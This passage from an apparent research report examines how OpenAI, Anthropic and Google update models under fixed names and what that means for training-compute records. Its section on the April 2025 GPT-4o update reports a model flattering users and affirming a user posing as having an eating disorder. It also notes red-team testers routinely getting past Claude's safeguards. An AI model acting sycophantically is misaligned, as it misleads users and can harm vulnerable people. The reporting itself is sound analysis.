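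This arrangement is useful because it ties each test result to a particular release, but none of the five records appears to give a training compute value. The figure of 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP comes from Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, where GPT-4o has a single row. Epoch AI deliberately does not count different releases built on the same model separately in this list. The row doesn't specify which version of GPT-4o it refers to, and Epoch AI's page titled just "GPT-4o" describes the November 2024 version.

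Estimating a separate figure for each version by the same method would not solve the problem. Epoch AI inferred the existing figure from benchmark scores, and when it tested the method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If OpenAI had made the January update by training the existing model on as many tokens again as the original run used, the model's cumulative compute would have doubled, a change still smaller than the method's average error.

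### Retirement

OpenAI told developers on 18 November 2025 that it would remove chatgpt-4o-latest from the API, according to its *Deprecations*. The notice covered only this alias, but VentureBeat reported it as the end of API access to GPT-4o, a natural reading of the name. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 and shut down the alias four days later. The dated snapshots stayed in the API, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI scheduled the May 2024 snapshot to shut down on 23 October 2026 and the other two on 14 January 2027.

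The GPT-4o versions from January and March 2025 had no identifiers of their own, and outsiders lost any remaining access to them in February 2026. Nobody outside OpenAI can now test the January weights on events from the spring of 2024. Researchers have only the answers and scores that people saved at the time, and they can use these only if someone also recorded the date of each test.

OpenAI still uses moving aliases. It recommended replacing chatgpt-4o-latest with gpt-5.1-chat-latest, which also followed ChatGPT's version and which OpenAI shut down in July 2026. Its successor, chat-latest, contains no model name, and OpenAI states that it will update the underlying snapshot regularly. OpenAI's record-keeping has improved in one respect. In February, March and November 2026, the changelog recorded the days on which OpenAI pointed such aliases to new weights, which it had not done for GPT-4o's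 updates in January and March 2025.

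## The April 2025 GPT-4o update and its withdrawal

In late April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new version of GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. The company restored the previous version within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published on 2 May, explains the failure in full and describes the company's usual procedure for updates. It is OpenAI's most detailed public account of how it updates a deployed model.

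### Three changes in five days

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". Developers could not yet use the new version through the API, according to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that there was "as usual" no official changelog. OpenAI's release notes have a short entry dated 25 April, but the company later admitted that the notes contained too little information.

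Users soon posted many screenshots of ChatGPT's replies on social media. One user told ChatGPT about saving a toaster from a runaway trolley at the cost of three cows and two cats, and ChatGPT replied that this was not "wrong", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Another user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, which ChatGPT provided.

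By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it edited the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT's behaviour changed three times in five days under the name GPT-4o, but only the first change introduced newly trained weights. The prompt edit required no training, and the rollback reused existing weights.

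### How the update went wrong

During the reinforcement learning stage of post-training, OpenAI scores each answer with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and appeal to users. The weight OpenAI gives each signal affects how the trained model behaves. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If only the main signal counts, training favours the candid answer. If the thumbs signal gets 30% of the weight, the candid answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.69, so training favours the flattering one.

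In its first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the update's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. By 2 May it suspected that changes which had each looked beneficial on their own had together weakened the main reward signal. Its automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had gone well. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

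None of this requires much compute. In the example, the developer trains on the same number of tokens with or without the thumbs signal. The failure was highly visible, in a product that OpenAI said 500 million people used each week. But as with GPT-4 in 2023, the visibility of a change does not show how much training produced it.

### Signs of a branch

OpenAI says it has made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. Each update "involves new post-training", which the company says it performs on "a pre-trained base model". It often tests many small adjustments to the training process separately before combining them in a single updated model.

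This description fits versions trained separately from a shared base model better than versions each trained from the one before. If OpenAI had made the April version by training the March version further, its description would probably start from the March version. The testing procedure also supports this reading. To find out whether an adjustment helps, a developer compares two training runs that start from the same checkpoint and differ only in that adjustment. The simplest way to combine the successful adjustments is to retrain from that checkpoint with all of them included.

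This evidence is inconclusive. The passage on post-training is general and would be true of GPT-4o's first release even if OpenAI had built every later version on the one before. OpenAI could also make the comparison with models trained from any shared checkpoint, including the latest release. It could have combined the changes by averaging the weights of several models, but it refers to combining adjustments to the training process, which sounds more like a single new training run.

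The separate tests also use compute that a model's total may not include. If a developer tests ten adjustments in runs of 10²² FLOP each and then trains the release in a run of 4×10²² FLOP, the tests use 2.5 times as much compute as the final run and contribute nothing to the released weights.

OpenAI's count of five updates is hard to match with its model release notes, which list six updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT between August 2024 and 25 April 2025. An October 2024 entry, about a version of GPT-4o trained to work with OpenAI's "canvas" editing window, could count as a seventh. OpenAI doesn't say which five it counted. The number affects the latest version's cumulative training compute only if each update was trained from the previous one.

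The April update may also have involved more than "new post-training". The January 2025 update, presumably one of the five, moved GPT-4o's training data cutoff forward by seven months, which may have required continued pre-training. For April, OpenAI lists "fresher data" among the candidate improvements, a phrase close to the one it used in January for the change that moved the cutoff. Here too, it could mean either recent example answers for tuning or newer text for continued pre-training, which could take far more compute. The April release note does not mention a new cutoff, so recent example answers are somewhat more likely, but it would be a mistake to record the update as only preference tuning.

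### What OpenAI left out

The account omits four facts that would help outsiders estimate the update compute:

- the number of tokens OpenAI trained on or generated
- the FLOP
- the number of chips and how long they ran
- the parent checkpoint, from which the training started

The parent checkpoint is probably the easiest of these to disclose, since naming it would reveal little about OpenAI's data or methods. The disclosure would show whether the update belonged to a branch or a chain, but not how large the update was.

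The release dates only loosely limit how much training compute the update could have used. The April rollout began four weeks after the March update. In that time, the 20,000-chip cluster from the earlier examples could perform about half the computation that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4o. OpenAI may have used more chips or started before the March release, so the total could be higher.

### The accounts after a rollback

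Suppose GPT-4o's base model took 3.80×10²⁵ FLOP, and OpenAI then used 4×10²³ FLOP of post-training for the March version and 5×10²³ for the April one. Ignoring all earlier versions, the totals are:

| | Separate branches (FLOP) | Chain (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| March version | 3.84×10²⁵ | 3.84×10²⁵ |
| April version | 3.85×10²⁵ | 3.89×10²⁵ |
| Restored March version | 3.84×10²⁵ | 3.84×10²⁵ |
| All compute OpenAI used | 3.89×10²⁵ | 3.89×10²⁵ |

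The rollback lowers the cumulative compute of the model behind the name by 1×10²³ FLOP if the versions are branches, and by 5×10²³ FLOP if they form a chain. OpenAI's total compute use stays the same because the April training had already taken place, but that training contributed nothing to the restored weights. If the versions are branches, a rollback can also raise the model's cumulative compute, when the withdrawn version had less post-training than the one before it. A register that kept only the newest figure for "GPT-4o" would therefore have been wrong about the model people were using on 30 April.

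If OpenAI had fixed the withdrawn weights by training them further, the next version's training compute would have included the whole April run. OpenAI said it was testing fixes but did not say which weights it was starting from. Its model release notes list no further retraining of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Either ChatGPT kept the restored weights until GPT-4o's retirement in February 2026, or OpenAI changed them again without listing the change.

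#### Which version came back

OpenAI called the restored model only "the previous GPT-4o version". *The User Is Always… a Genius!* identifies it as gpt-4o-2024-11-20 and the withdrawn model as gpt-4o-2025-04-25, but gives no source for either name. The April name matches no dated snapshot OpenAI is known to have offered, so it may only be a label in OpenAI's style. The November name belongs to a real API snapshot, but OpenAI updated ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o twice between that snapshot and the April update, in January and March 2025.

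OpenAI may have had a reason to go back further than March, because Altman blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" for the flattery, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*. Still, "previous" most naturally means the March version.

The difference could be large, because returning to the November version would have removed whatever training gave GPT-4o its June 2024 cutoff. Until OpenAI retired ChatGPT's versions of GPT-4o, users could probably have checked whether the rollback went back that far by turning web search off and asking the model a few questions about events in the spring of 2024.

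### Release notes since May 2025

In its 2 May post, OpenAI promised to announce updates to ChatGPT's models "whether 'subtle' or not" and to explain their known limitations. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) was pleased that users would finally get release notes.

The first lapse came about a month later. On 6 June OpenAI announced that it was withdrawing a snapshot of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, because its monitoring tools had detected an increase in flagged content. The company had deployed the snapshot less than a week earlier to improve the length of responses. Its model release notes list the withdrawal but not the deployment.

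OpenAI documented later updates better. The table combines the model release notes with OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* and leaves out changes that OpenAI attributed to the system prompt or thinking time.

| Date | Model | Change OpenAI described |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October 2025 | GPT-5 Instant | Better responses to people in distress |
| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured tone, clearer advice |
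| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasing phrases at the end of answers |
| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Easier to read, fewer long or bulleted answers |
| 24 June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Better at complex instructions and carrying context |
| 6 August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, in chat only | More reliable facts, more focused answers |
| 16 October 2026 | GPT-6 Pro | Faster, better with tools, several agents in parallel |

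Only the October 2025 entry refers to training, and none of the seven entries gives a compute figure or a parent checkpoint. Some of the changes may not have involved new weights. The GPT-6 Pro improvements, for example, could come partly from new software around the model.

The descriptions rarely help to tell these possibilities apart. On 22 January 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational and better at adapting its tone to the context, and labelled this a system prompt update. In the February entry, 19 days later, OpenAI also promised a tone that suited the conversation better, but called the change simply an "update". A reader could not tell from the descriptions of tone alone which change had involved training.

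OpenAI kept its promise about known limitations less well. It listed them for a voice update and for o3-pro in June 2025, but not for any of the seven entries in the table.

Researchers also need to check more than one page, because the June and August 2026 updates appear in the ChatGPT release notes but not in a copy of the model release notes from later in August. The omissions look more like patchy record-keeping than concealment, since the model release notes also omit the launches of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

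#### Safety scores for an update

The October 2025 update to GPT-5 Instant is the best documented. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) appeared 24 days after the rollout and compares two versions, labelled gpt-5-aug-15 and gpt-5-oct-3. In a test with conversations showing signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, the share of answers that complied with OpenAI's policies rose from 27% to 93%. In a test on unhealthy emotional dependence, it rose from 51% to 98%. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the older version was likely to score low.

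Accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, fell from 46% to 44%. Large gains in the targeted area with almost no change in factual recall would be expected from narrow tuning, but they do not rule out a larger training run. The addendum gives no information on training data or compute, though the dated labels show which version received each score.

OpenAI also issues addenda when a model's name changes, as it did with the *GPT‑5.1 Instant and GPT‑5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*. For GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI (2026) warned that it was "continually iterating on our models" and that the scores in the system card applied to the version shipped on 26 February. The card therefore does not cover the 16 March update.

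#### Changes without announced training

In early 2026 OpenAI changed how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasoned before answering. On 10 January it lowered the Standard and Light settings because users preferred faster responses, and mistakenly lowered Extended too. It made another small cut to Standard on 3 February and restored Extended the next day. The model release notes list all three changes under 4 February, 25 days after the first.

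OpenAI announced no training for any of them, so by its account they used no training compute. But less time to reason can make a model's answers worse, so anyone who tested the Extended setting in late January could have concluded that OpenAI had replaced the model.

#### One name, several versions at once

The August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 Sol applied only to ordinary chat. OpenAI left the model unchanged in Work, its agent for longer tasks, and in Codex, its programming tool, so the name then referred to two versions of the model.

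GPT-6 Sol is a similar case. OpenAI released it in Work and Codex on 22 September and brought it to chat on 7 October, with answers that can include charts, forms and buttons. The company had trained GPT-6 to choose the layout of its answers, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Gets GPT-6 And Intelligent UI For Interactive Answers*, and did not change the Work and Codex models. Neither the release notes nor the news report makes clear whether the two versions of GPT-6 Sol have the same weights.

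On 29 September, a week after releasing GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI released an updated model under a new number, GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* calls it "an upgrade to GPT‑6 Sol". In November, the company brought a chat-tuned version of GPT-6.2 Sol to chat, Levytam (2026) reports in *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab*. If the tuning changed the weights, GPT-6.2 Sol has at least two cumulative compute figures, and which one applies depends on the part of ChatGPT a person is using.

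## The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024

On 22 October 2024, Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same name as the version from June. The price and speed stayed the same, according to Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), and so did the knowledge cutoff of April 2024. Yet Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, which contains the test results, describes the upgrade as one of "two new models", along with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku.

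Unlike ChatGPT's versions of GPT-4o, the upgrade had its own dated identifier. Programmers could request claude-3-5-sonnet-20240620 or claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022, and only those who used the alias claude-3-5-sonnet-latest moved to the new weights automatically. *Claude Sonnet 3.5.1 and Haiku 3.5*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces an exchange in which Sam McAllister of Anthropic explained this to the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had asked why a substantially different model wasn't called 3.6. McAllister replied that 3.5 was already a poor name and that Anthropic didn't want to add another confusing decimal.

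People made up their own names for the upgraded model. Many users called it 3.6, thezvi called it 3.5.1, and the US government's AI Safety Institute called it "Sonnet 3.5 (new)" in its technical report (US AISI, 2024). In a November 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, admitted that "we should have had a better name" (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*).

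In the same interview, Amodei said that Anthropic had never changed a model's weights without telling anyone, with one small exception, an A/B test it ran for a day or two before the release. A fraction of users got the new version without knowing it, and some of them remarked that Claude had got a lot better. For those users, the same name referred to two sets of weights before the announcement.

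### Old and new scores

Anthropic published scores for both versions on the same tests, which OpenAI did not do for its updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

| Test | June version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 33.4% | 49.0% |
| Anthropic's internal coding test | 64% | 78% |
| TAU-bench, retail customer service | 62.6% | 69.2% |
| TAU-bench, airline customer service | 36.0% | 46.0% |
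| MATH | 71.1% | 78.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.4% | 65.0% |
| MMLU Pro (a harder MMLU) | 75.1% | 78.0% |
| MMLU, with five examples in the prompt | 88.7% | 88.7% |
| DocVQA (questions about documents) | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| Toxic WildChat requests refused | 96.4% | 89.2% |
| Harmless WildChat requests refused | 11.0% | 5.3% |
| Harmless XSTest requests refused | 1.7% | 4.3% |

The biggest gains were on agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools. The new version solved 78 more of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, far too many to be chance. The difference was much harder to notice in ordinary conversation. Raters who chatted with both versions about coding preferred the new one only 52% of the time.

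The new version refused fewer toxic requests and fewer harmless ones in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, which suggests a higher threshold for refusing. But it refused more requests in XSTest, which consists partly of harmless requests that look dangerous. Refusals depend mostly on post-training, so Anthropic probably changed that stage. Anthropic also states that it trained the model on examples of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads.

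So some additional post-training is not in doubt. The scores leave open how much there was, and whether Anthropic did more pre-training as well.

### Reading the pattern

Anthropic probably did much heavier post-training on the same base model. Reinforcement learning suits agentic coding because a program can check whether a bug fix passes its tests. The score on MMLU, which depends more on facts learned in pre-training, didn't change. The unchanged cutoff also suggests that the base model is the same.

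Claude 3.5 Haiku has a knowledge cutoff of July 2024, so Anthropic had more recent text ready for training by the October release. If the company had done a lot more pre-training on Sonnet that summer, it would have had good reason to include some of this text. But a new run that began in May could not have included it, and might still have finished in time for October.

Some users looked for signs of shared ancestry in the model's habits. One, known as Janus, noticed that both versions drew ASCII art in a very similar style, and that the older Claude 3 Sonnet's style was less similar. Janus guessed that the two versions were "like different forks". But two base models trained on much the same text might also share a drawing style.

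The case for post-training alone also has weaknesses. MMLU is a poor gauge of pre-training once scores approach 90%. The June version of 3.5 Sonnet scored 88.7%, only 1.9 percentage points above the 86.8% of Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's largest model from the previous generation, but it gained nine points over Opus on GPQA Diamond. MMLU scores would therefore probably have stayed flat in October even if Anthropic had done a fair amount of extra pre-training. Scores on the harder MMLU Pro did rise by almost three points in October, although either better reasoning or better knowledge could explain that gain.

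The cutoff also doesn't rule out more pre-training on older text. If Anthropic had trained the base model on another two trillion tokens of old code, SWE-bench scores might well have risen while MMLU and the cutoff stayed the same. Either this continued pre-training or the tuning would fit the pattern in the table, but in the first section's worked example, the pre-training takes 200 times as much compute.

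The unchanged price and speed are also consistent with a completely new base model of the same size, which would cost the same to run. When Fridman asked why the upgrade wasn't called 3.6, Amodei said that naming schemes tend to break down, partly because a developer can improve its pre-training and get a better model with "the same size and shape" as before. He was talking about model names in general and did not say this had happened with Sonnet.

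As with GPT-4 in 2023, broad changes in a model do not necessarily mean it had much more training. In the interview, Amodei said that fine-tuning a model to say "certainly" less often would change a hundred other things. Scores on agentic tests can also rise without training. On OSWorld, a test of using a computer through screenshots, the October version's success rate went from 14.9% to 22% when Anthropic improved the prompt and allowed 50 steps instead of 15.

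### What Amodei said about the training

Fridman asked what explained the new 3.5 Sonnet's leap in programming performance. Amodei answered that it was "across the board", in the pre-training, the post-training and the evaluations. Taken literally, his answer means the October version had new pre-training.

But Amodei illustrated the answer with a coding benchmark on which models had gone from about 3% to about 50%. The October upgrade accounts for only the last part of that rise, from 33% to 49%, so he may have been describing several generations of models. Earlier in the interview, Fridman had asked whether there was extra pre-training between Claude 3 and Claude 3.5. Amodei replied that Anthropic's teams each improve their own part of the process and that a new model gets all the improvements at once. These answers don't establish how the October upgrade was trained, so it would be unsafe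 to record it in a database as "post-training only".

#### The cost of which Sonnet?

In January 2025, Amodei disclosed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's to train". Willison said he had not seen this shared anywhere before.

The figure almost certainly belongs to the June version. Amodei dated Sonnet's training to 9–12 months before the essay, which means between late January and late April 2024. He also wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was released 15 months after GPT-4, which is June 2024. But he used the name without a date, three months after the October version became available to everyone, so a reader could easily attribute the cost to the wrong version.

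The cost gives a very rough compute estimate. If "a few" tens of millions of dollars means two to five, and an Nvidia H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak speed, training the June version took between 1.4×10²⁵ and 3.6×10²⁵ FLOP. Anthropic's actual chips and prices may have been quite different. Even an exact conversion would not reveal an update, since continued pre-training at 13% of a $30 million run would add only about $4 million.

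If Anthropic did only post-training, Amodei's remarks about reinforcement learning are more useful. He wrote that all companies were still spending little on this stage and that going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. His amounts were illustrative, and he was referring to reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason step by step. At the same assumed chip price, $1 million buys about 7×10²³ FLOP, roughly 3% of a $30 million run. That is a reasonable guess at the scale of a post-training update in 2024, but it remains a guess for this update.

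Amodei also denied rumours that a larger or more expensive model was involved in training 3.5 Sonnet. If he meant only the June version, the denial doesn't cover the upgrade, and the upgrade's compute total could include compute that a larger model used to generate training data.

### The trigger that the upgrade did not reach

The most informative sentence about compute in Anthropic's addendum is in the final section, on safety commitments. Anthropic writes that the two new models "did not trigger the full evaluation protocol" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. A new version of the policy had taken effect on 15 October, one week before the release.

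Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the company first makes a preliminary assessment to find out whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one that went through a comprehensive assessment. Either of these conditions is enough:

- The model performs notably better on automated tests in risk-relevant domains, by a margin worth a factor of four or more in "effective compute".
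- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out capabilities have accumulated, measured in calendar time.

The Responsible Scaling Officer, an Anthropic employee, may order a comprehensive assessment even when neither condition applies. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since then, and the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is version 3.4.

Effective compute expresses a model's performance as an amount of training compute. A new model has four times the effective compute of a baseline if it performs as well as the baseline would have with four times the training compute, whether the improvement came from more FLOP, better algorithms or better data.

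Anthropic does not name the baseline, but it was probably Claude 3 Opus. The *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, from June 2024, states that the original 3.5 Sonnet had also stayed below the fourfold threshold and that Anthropic had previously run the full protocol on Opus. Unless Anthropic ran another full assessment between June and October, it compared the upgrade with Opus, not with the version being replaced.

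#### A bound on the training compute

If the trigger works as described, it puts an upper limit on the upgrade's cumulative compute. Let B be the training compute of the baseline model, C the cumulative compute of the upgrade, and a the factor by which better methods made each FLOP of the upgrade's training more effective. The upgrade's effective compute is then aC/B times that of the baseline. Since this ratio stayed below four:

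C < 4B/a

Anthropic has not published B, C or a. Suppose that Opus took 3×10²⁵ FLOP and the June version of Sonnet 2×10²⁵, which is about what its cost suggests. If Anthropic made the October version by training the June version further, the limits are:

| Efficiency gain since the baseline (a) | Limit on cumulative compute (FLOP) | Limit on update compute (FLOP) | Share of the June version's compute |
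|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2×10²⁶ | 1.0×10²⁶ | 500% |
| 2 | 6×10²⁵ | 4×10²⁵ | 200% |
| 4 | 3×10²⁵ | 1×10²⁵ | 50% |

Amodei guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, so the last row is realistic if the methods behind Opus and the upgrade were a year apart. Even in that row, the update could be half as large as all the training before it. In all three rows, the update could also be a new base model of Sonnet's size, which would again take about 2×10²⁵ FLOP. The bound excludes only updates that hardly anyone would have suspected.

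The bound may not apply to post-training. The policy's footnote defines effective compute by the performance of a pretrained model, and Anthropic planned to track it during pre-training. A critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic announcing our updated responsible scaling policy*, quotes Anthropic's explanation of the rule and adds in brackets that the fourfold threshold excludes post-training. On this reading, Anthropic could have used any number of FLOP for reinforcement learning without raising the upgrade's effective compute. Only the six-month condition would cover such training, and it measures time rather than compute.

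Whether six months of improvements had accumulated by the October upgrade depends on the start date, which Anthropic does not explain. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, more than seven months before the upgrade, but dated its evaluation report May 2024, less than six months before. The forum critique points out that the original policy required evaluations every three months to monitor fine-tuning. Anthropic changed that interval because it had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over better testing. Under the old rule, a new round would have been due before October, even counting from the June release of 3.5 Sonnet.

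Nobody outside Anthropic is known to have checked the fourfold comparison. The company chose the tests, measured the result and reported only that the models had not triggered the protocol, not how close they came. It also reviewed its own compliance with the policy. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes a few lapses from the first year, such as a set of evaluations that finished three days late. It also mentions that standard techniques might have slightly improved the models' performance on some tests. A similar underestimate of performance in the preliminary assessment would make effective compute look lower than it was.

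### Safety tests without a compute figure

A model below the "notably more capable" standard needs no further testing under the policy. Anthropic tested anyway how well the upgrade could help with weapons of mass destruction, hack, and work autonomously on software. It found stronger capabilities in all three areas, but none that required the next level of safeguards.

The US and UK AI Safety Institutes also tested the upgrade before its release, as did METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. US AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* uses both institutes' tests to compare the upgrade with the June version and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. Some results were close. The upgrade solved 13 of the US institute's 40 hacking challenges, and the best of the other models solved 14. In another US test, models had to improve the quality or speed of a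 machine learning model. The upgrade achieved 57% of the best human improvement on average, compared with 48% for the next best model.

The UK institute found similarly mixed results. The upgrade narrowly led the best of the other models on software engineering tasks, 66% to 64%, but had a wider lead on general reasoning, 47% to 35%. Both institutes could routinely get around the safeguards they tested.

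These comparisons are with the best of three models, which was not necessarily the June version of Sonnet, so the headline figures don't isolate what the update added. Even if they did, they would not reveal the update's training compute, because the testers could run every test on the finished model without knowing how many tokens Anthropic had trained it on or which checkpoint it had started from. Neither the institutes' summary nor Anthropic's two addenda gives a training compute figure for either version.

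## Gemini's experimental and preview checkpoints

Google's dated model identifiers have been less reliable than those of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose dated snapshots developers can normally expect to stay the same. On 6 May 2025, Google released a new version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and pointed an older identifier, gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25, to the new weights, so applications that requested the March model by its date got the May model.

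### Google's release stages

Google offers Gemini models to developers as experimental, preview or stable versions, along with aliases ending in "latest". Google's documentation, in a copy from July 2026, describes them as follows:

| Type | Example | What Google says about permanence |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | gemini-3.5-flash | "Usually" doesn't change |
| Preview | gemini-2.5-flash-preview-09-2025 | At least two weeks' notice before deprecation |
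| Latest | gemini-flash-latest | Moves with every new release, with two weeks' notice by email |
| Experimental | gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25 | Not stable, and access may change |

None of these descriptions explains whether a date in an identifier fixes the weights.

In early 2025 Google warned that it could swap one experimental model for another without notice. On the same page, it told developers that they could get the newest experimental version by leaving the date out of the model name, as in gemini-2.0-pro-exp. This option would have little point if dated names also switched to newer models, so developers had some reason to think that a dated name would keep referring to the same model.

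Some experimental releases were also hard to place in a model family. In November 2024 Google released gemini-exp-1114 and, a week later, gemini-exp-1121. These names contain a date but no version number. Google's changelog describes the first model only as "powerful" and the second only as "even more powerful". It has no entry for gemini-exp-1206, whose name suggests a release on 6 December.

A table on Google's page about experimental models later listed a "base model" for each release, apparently meaning a product family and not a set of pre-trained weights. It listed gemini-exp-1206 under Gemini 2.0 Pro, a name that first appears in the changelog in February 2025. The two November models were listed under "Gemini". The table also gave gemini-exp-1206 as the replacement for two experimental versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, so a developer who followed it would have moved to a new generation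 of model. The table suggests that gemini-exp-1206 was an early version of Gemini 2.0 Pro, but it doesn't show how much more training Google did before the February release.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro's five identifiers

Google's changelog records the main steps in Gemini 2.5 Pro's history.

| Date in 2025 | What Google did |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Released gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25, free of charge |
| 4 April | Released gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25, with billing |
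| 6 May | Released gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06 and redirected preview-03-25 to it |
| 5 June | Released gemini-2.5-pro-preview-06-05 |
| 17 June | Released the stable version, gemini-2.5-pro |
| 26 June | Redirected preview-03-25 and preview-05-06 to the stable version; shut down exp-03-25 |
| 4 November | Scheduled all three preview identifiers to shut down on 2 December |

The two March identifiers apparently pointed to the same weights at first. Google published test results for "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" in April, but it had run the tests on gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25. 9to5Google reports that the stable version had "no changes from the 06-05 preview version", so it and the last preview were also the same model. The five identifiers therefore stood for three models. A database with one row per identifier would list two models too many, and adding up the compute in those rows would count some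 training twice.

Google published 13 test scores for both the March and May versions. The three that rose were all for coding. The score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, rose from 70.4% to 75.6%, and the score on Aider Polyglot rose by 2.5 or 4.1 percentage points, depending on the format the model used to edit code. The fourth coding score, on SWE-bench Verified, fell by 0.6 points. All nine scores outside coding fell, by between 0.2 and 3.8 points. Any one of these drops could be noise, but chance is unlikely to explain all nine.

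The pattern looks like the result of post-training aimed at coding, with slightly worse performance elsewhere. The stated knowledge cutoff stayed at January 2025, and the May version came out only six weeks after the March one. But as with the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, these facts don't rule out continued pre-training on older code.

The training compute used for the June update is no easier to estimate. Google said the update improved the model's style and structure, and reported a 24-point gain on the LMArena leaderboard. A gain of that size means voters would prefer the new version to the old one about 53% of the time, which light tuning could plausibly achieve.

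### The redirection of 6 May

Google recorded the redirection in its changelog and in its announcement, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, which told existing users that "no action is required". So it was not quite fair of developers to call the change silent, but they had no warning beforehand. Willison, in his own *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, admitted that he had rushed to add the new identifier to his software before reading that far in the announcement. He was "not a fan" of a clearly dated identifier suddenly leading to a new model.

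Gemini's API returns the name of the model that answered, so its replies also contained evidence of the change. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one developer posted data from a reply to a request for the March model. The version field contained gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06. The prompt had used 8,920 tokens and the whole exchange 17,112. The difference of 8,192 was the developer's output limit. The developer said the new model had used up the limit on internal reasoning. Another developer reported that requests which used to take 20 seconds now took more than five minutes.

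The version field helps only people who check it. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a paying customer described spending hours looking for a mistake in his own code. Weeks later, in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 discontinue plan*, a developer who had received an email about the end of the 05-06 version asked what would happen to 03-25 and wrote, "We're using it." A reply explained that the March model had been gone for weeks.

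The free experimental identifier still reached the original model. On 7 May a user tested it and got replies labelled gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25, according to the thread *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025). The user believed that Google had briefly redirected this identifier too and then reversed the change. Google had therefore changed the weights behind the paid identifier while, for a time, keeping those behind the free one, which carried the weakest promise of permanence. Developers in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* report that Google soon paused free API access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, citing high demand, which ended free access to the original model.

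A developer compared the March and May preview identifiers on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for businesses, using settings that make outputs nearly repeatable. The developer found that the two identifiers still led to different models there. If that is right, gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 referred to two sets of weights on the same day, depending on which Google service received the request.

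### The objection and Google's reply

The developer who started the protest thread, posting as H_Express, accepted that Google could change or withdraw preview models but objected that it had kept using a date that was no longer accurate. H_Express asked Google either to restore the March weights or to promise that dated identifiers would stay fixed and only "latest" aliases would change.

Other users replied that preview models had never been stable and that Google had warned everyone. This is a fair reading of Google's terms, but it is a better reason for withdrawing a model than for serving a different one under the old name. Google could have shut down the March identifier and let requests fail, although every application still using it would have stopped working at once. One developer would have preferred failed requests because an outage is easier to diagnose than a change in behavior.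 Google says that requests for a retired model typically return an error on Vertex AI.

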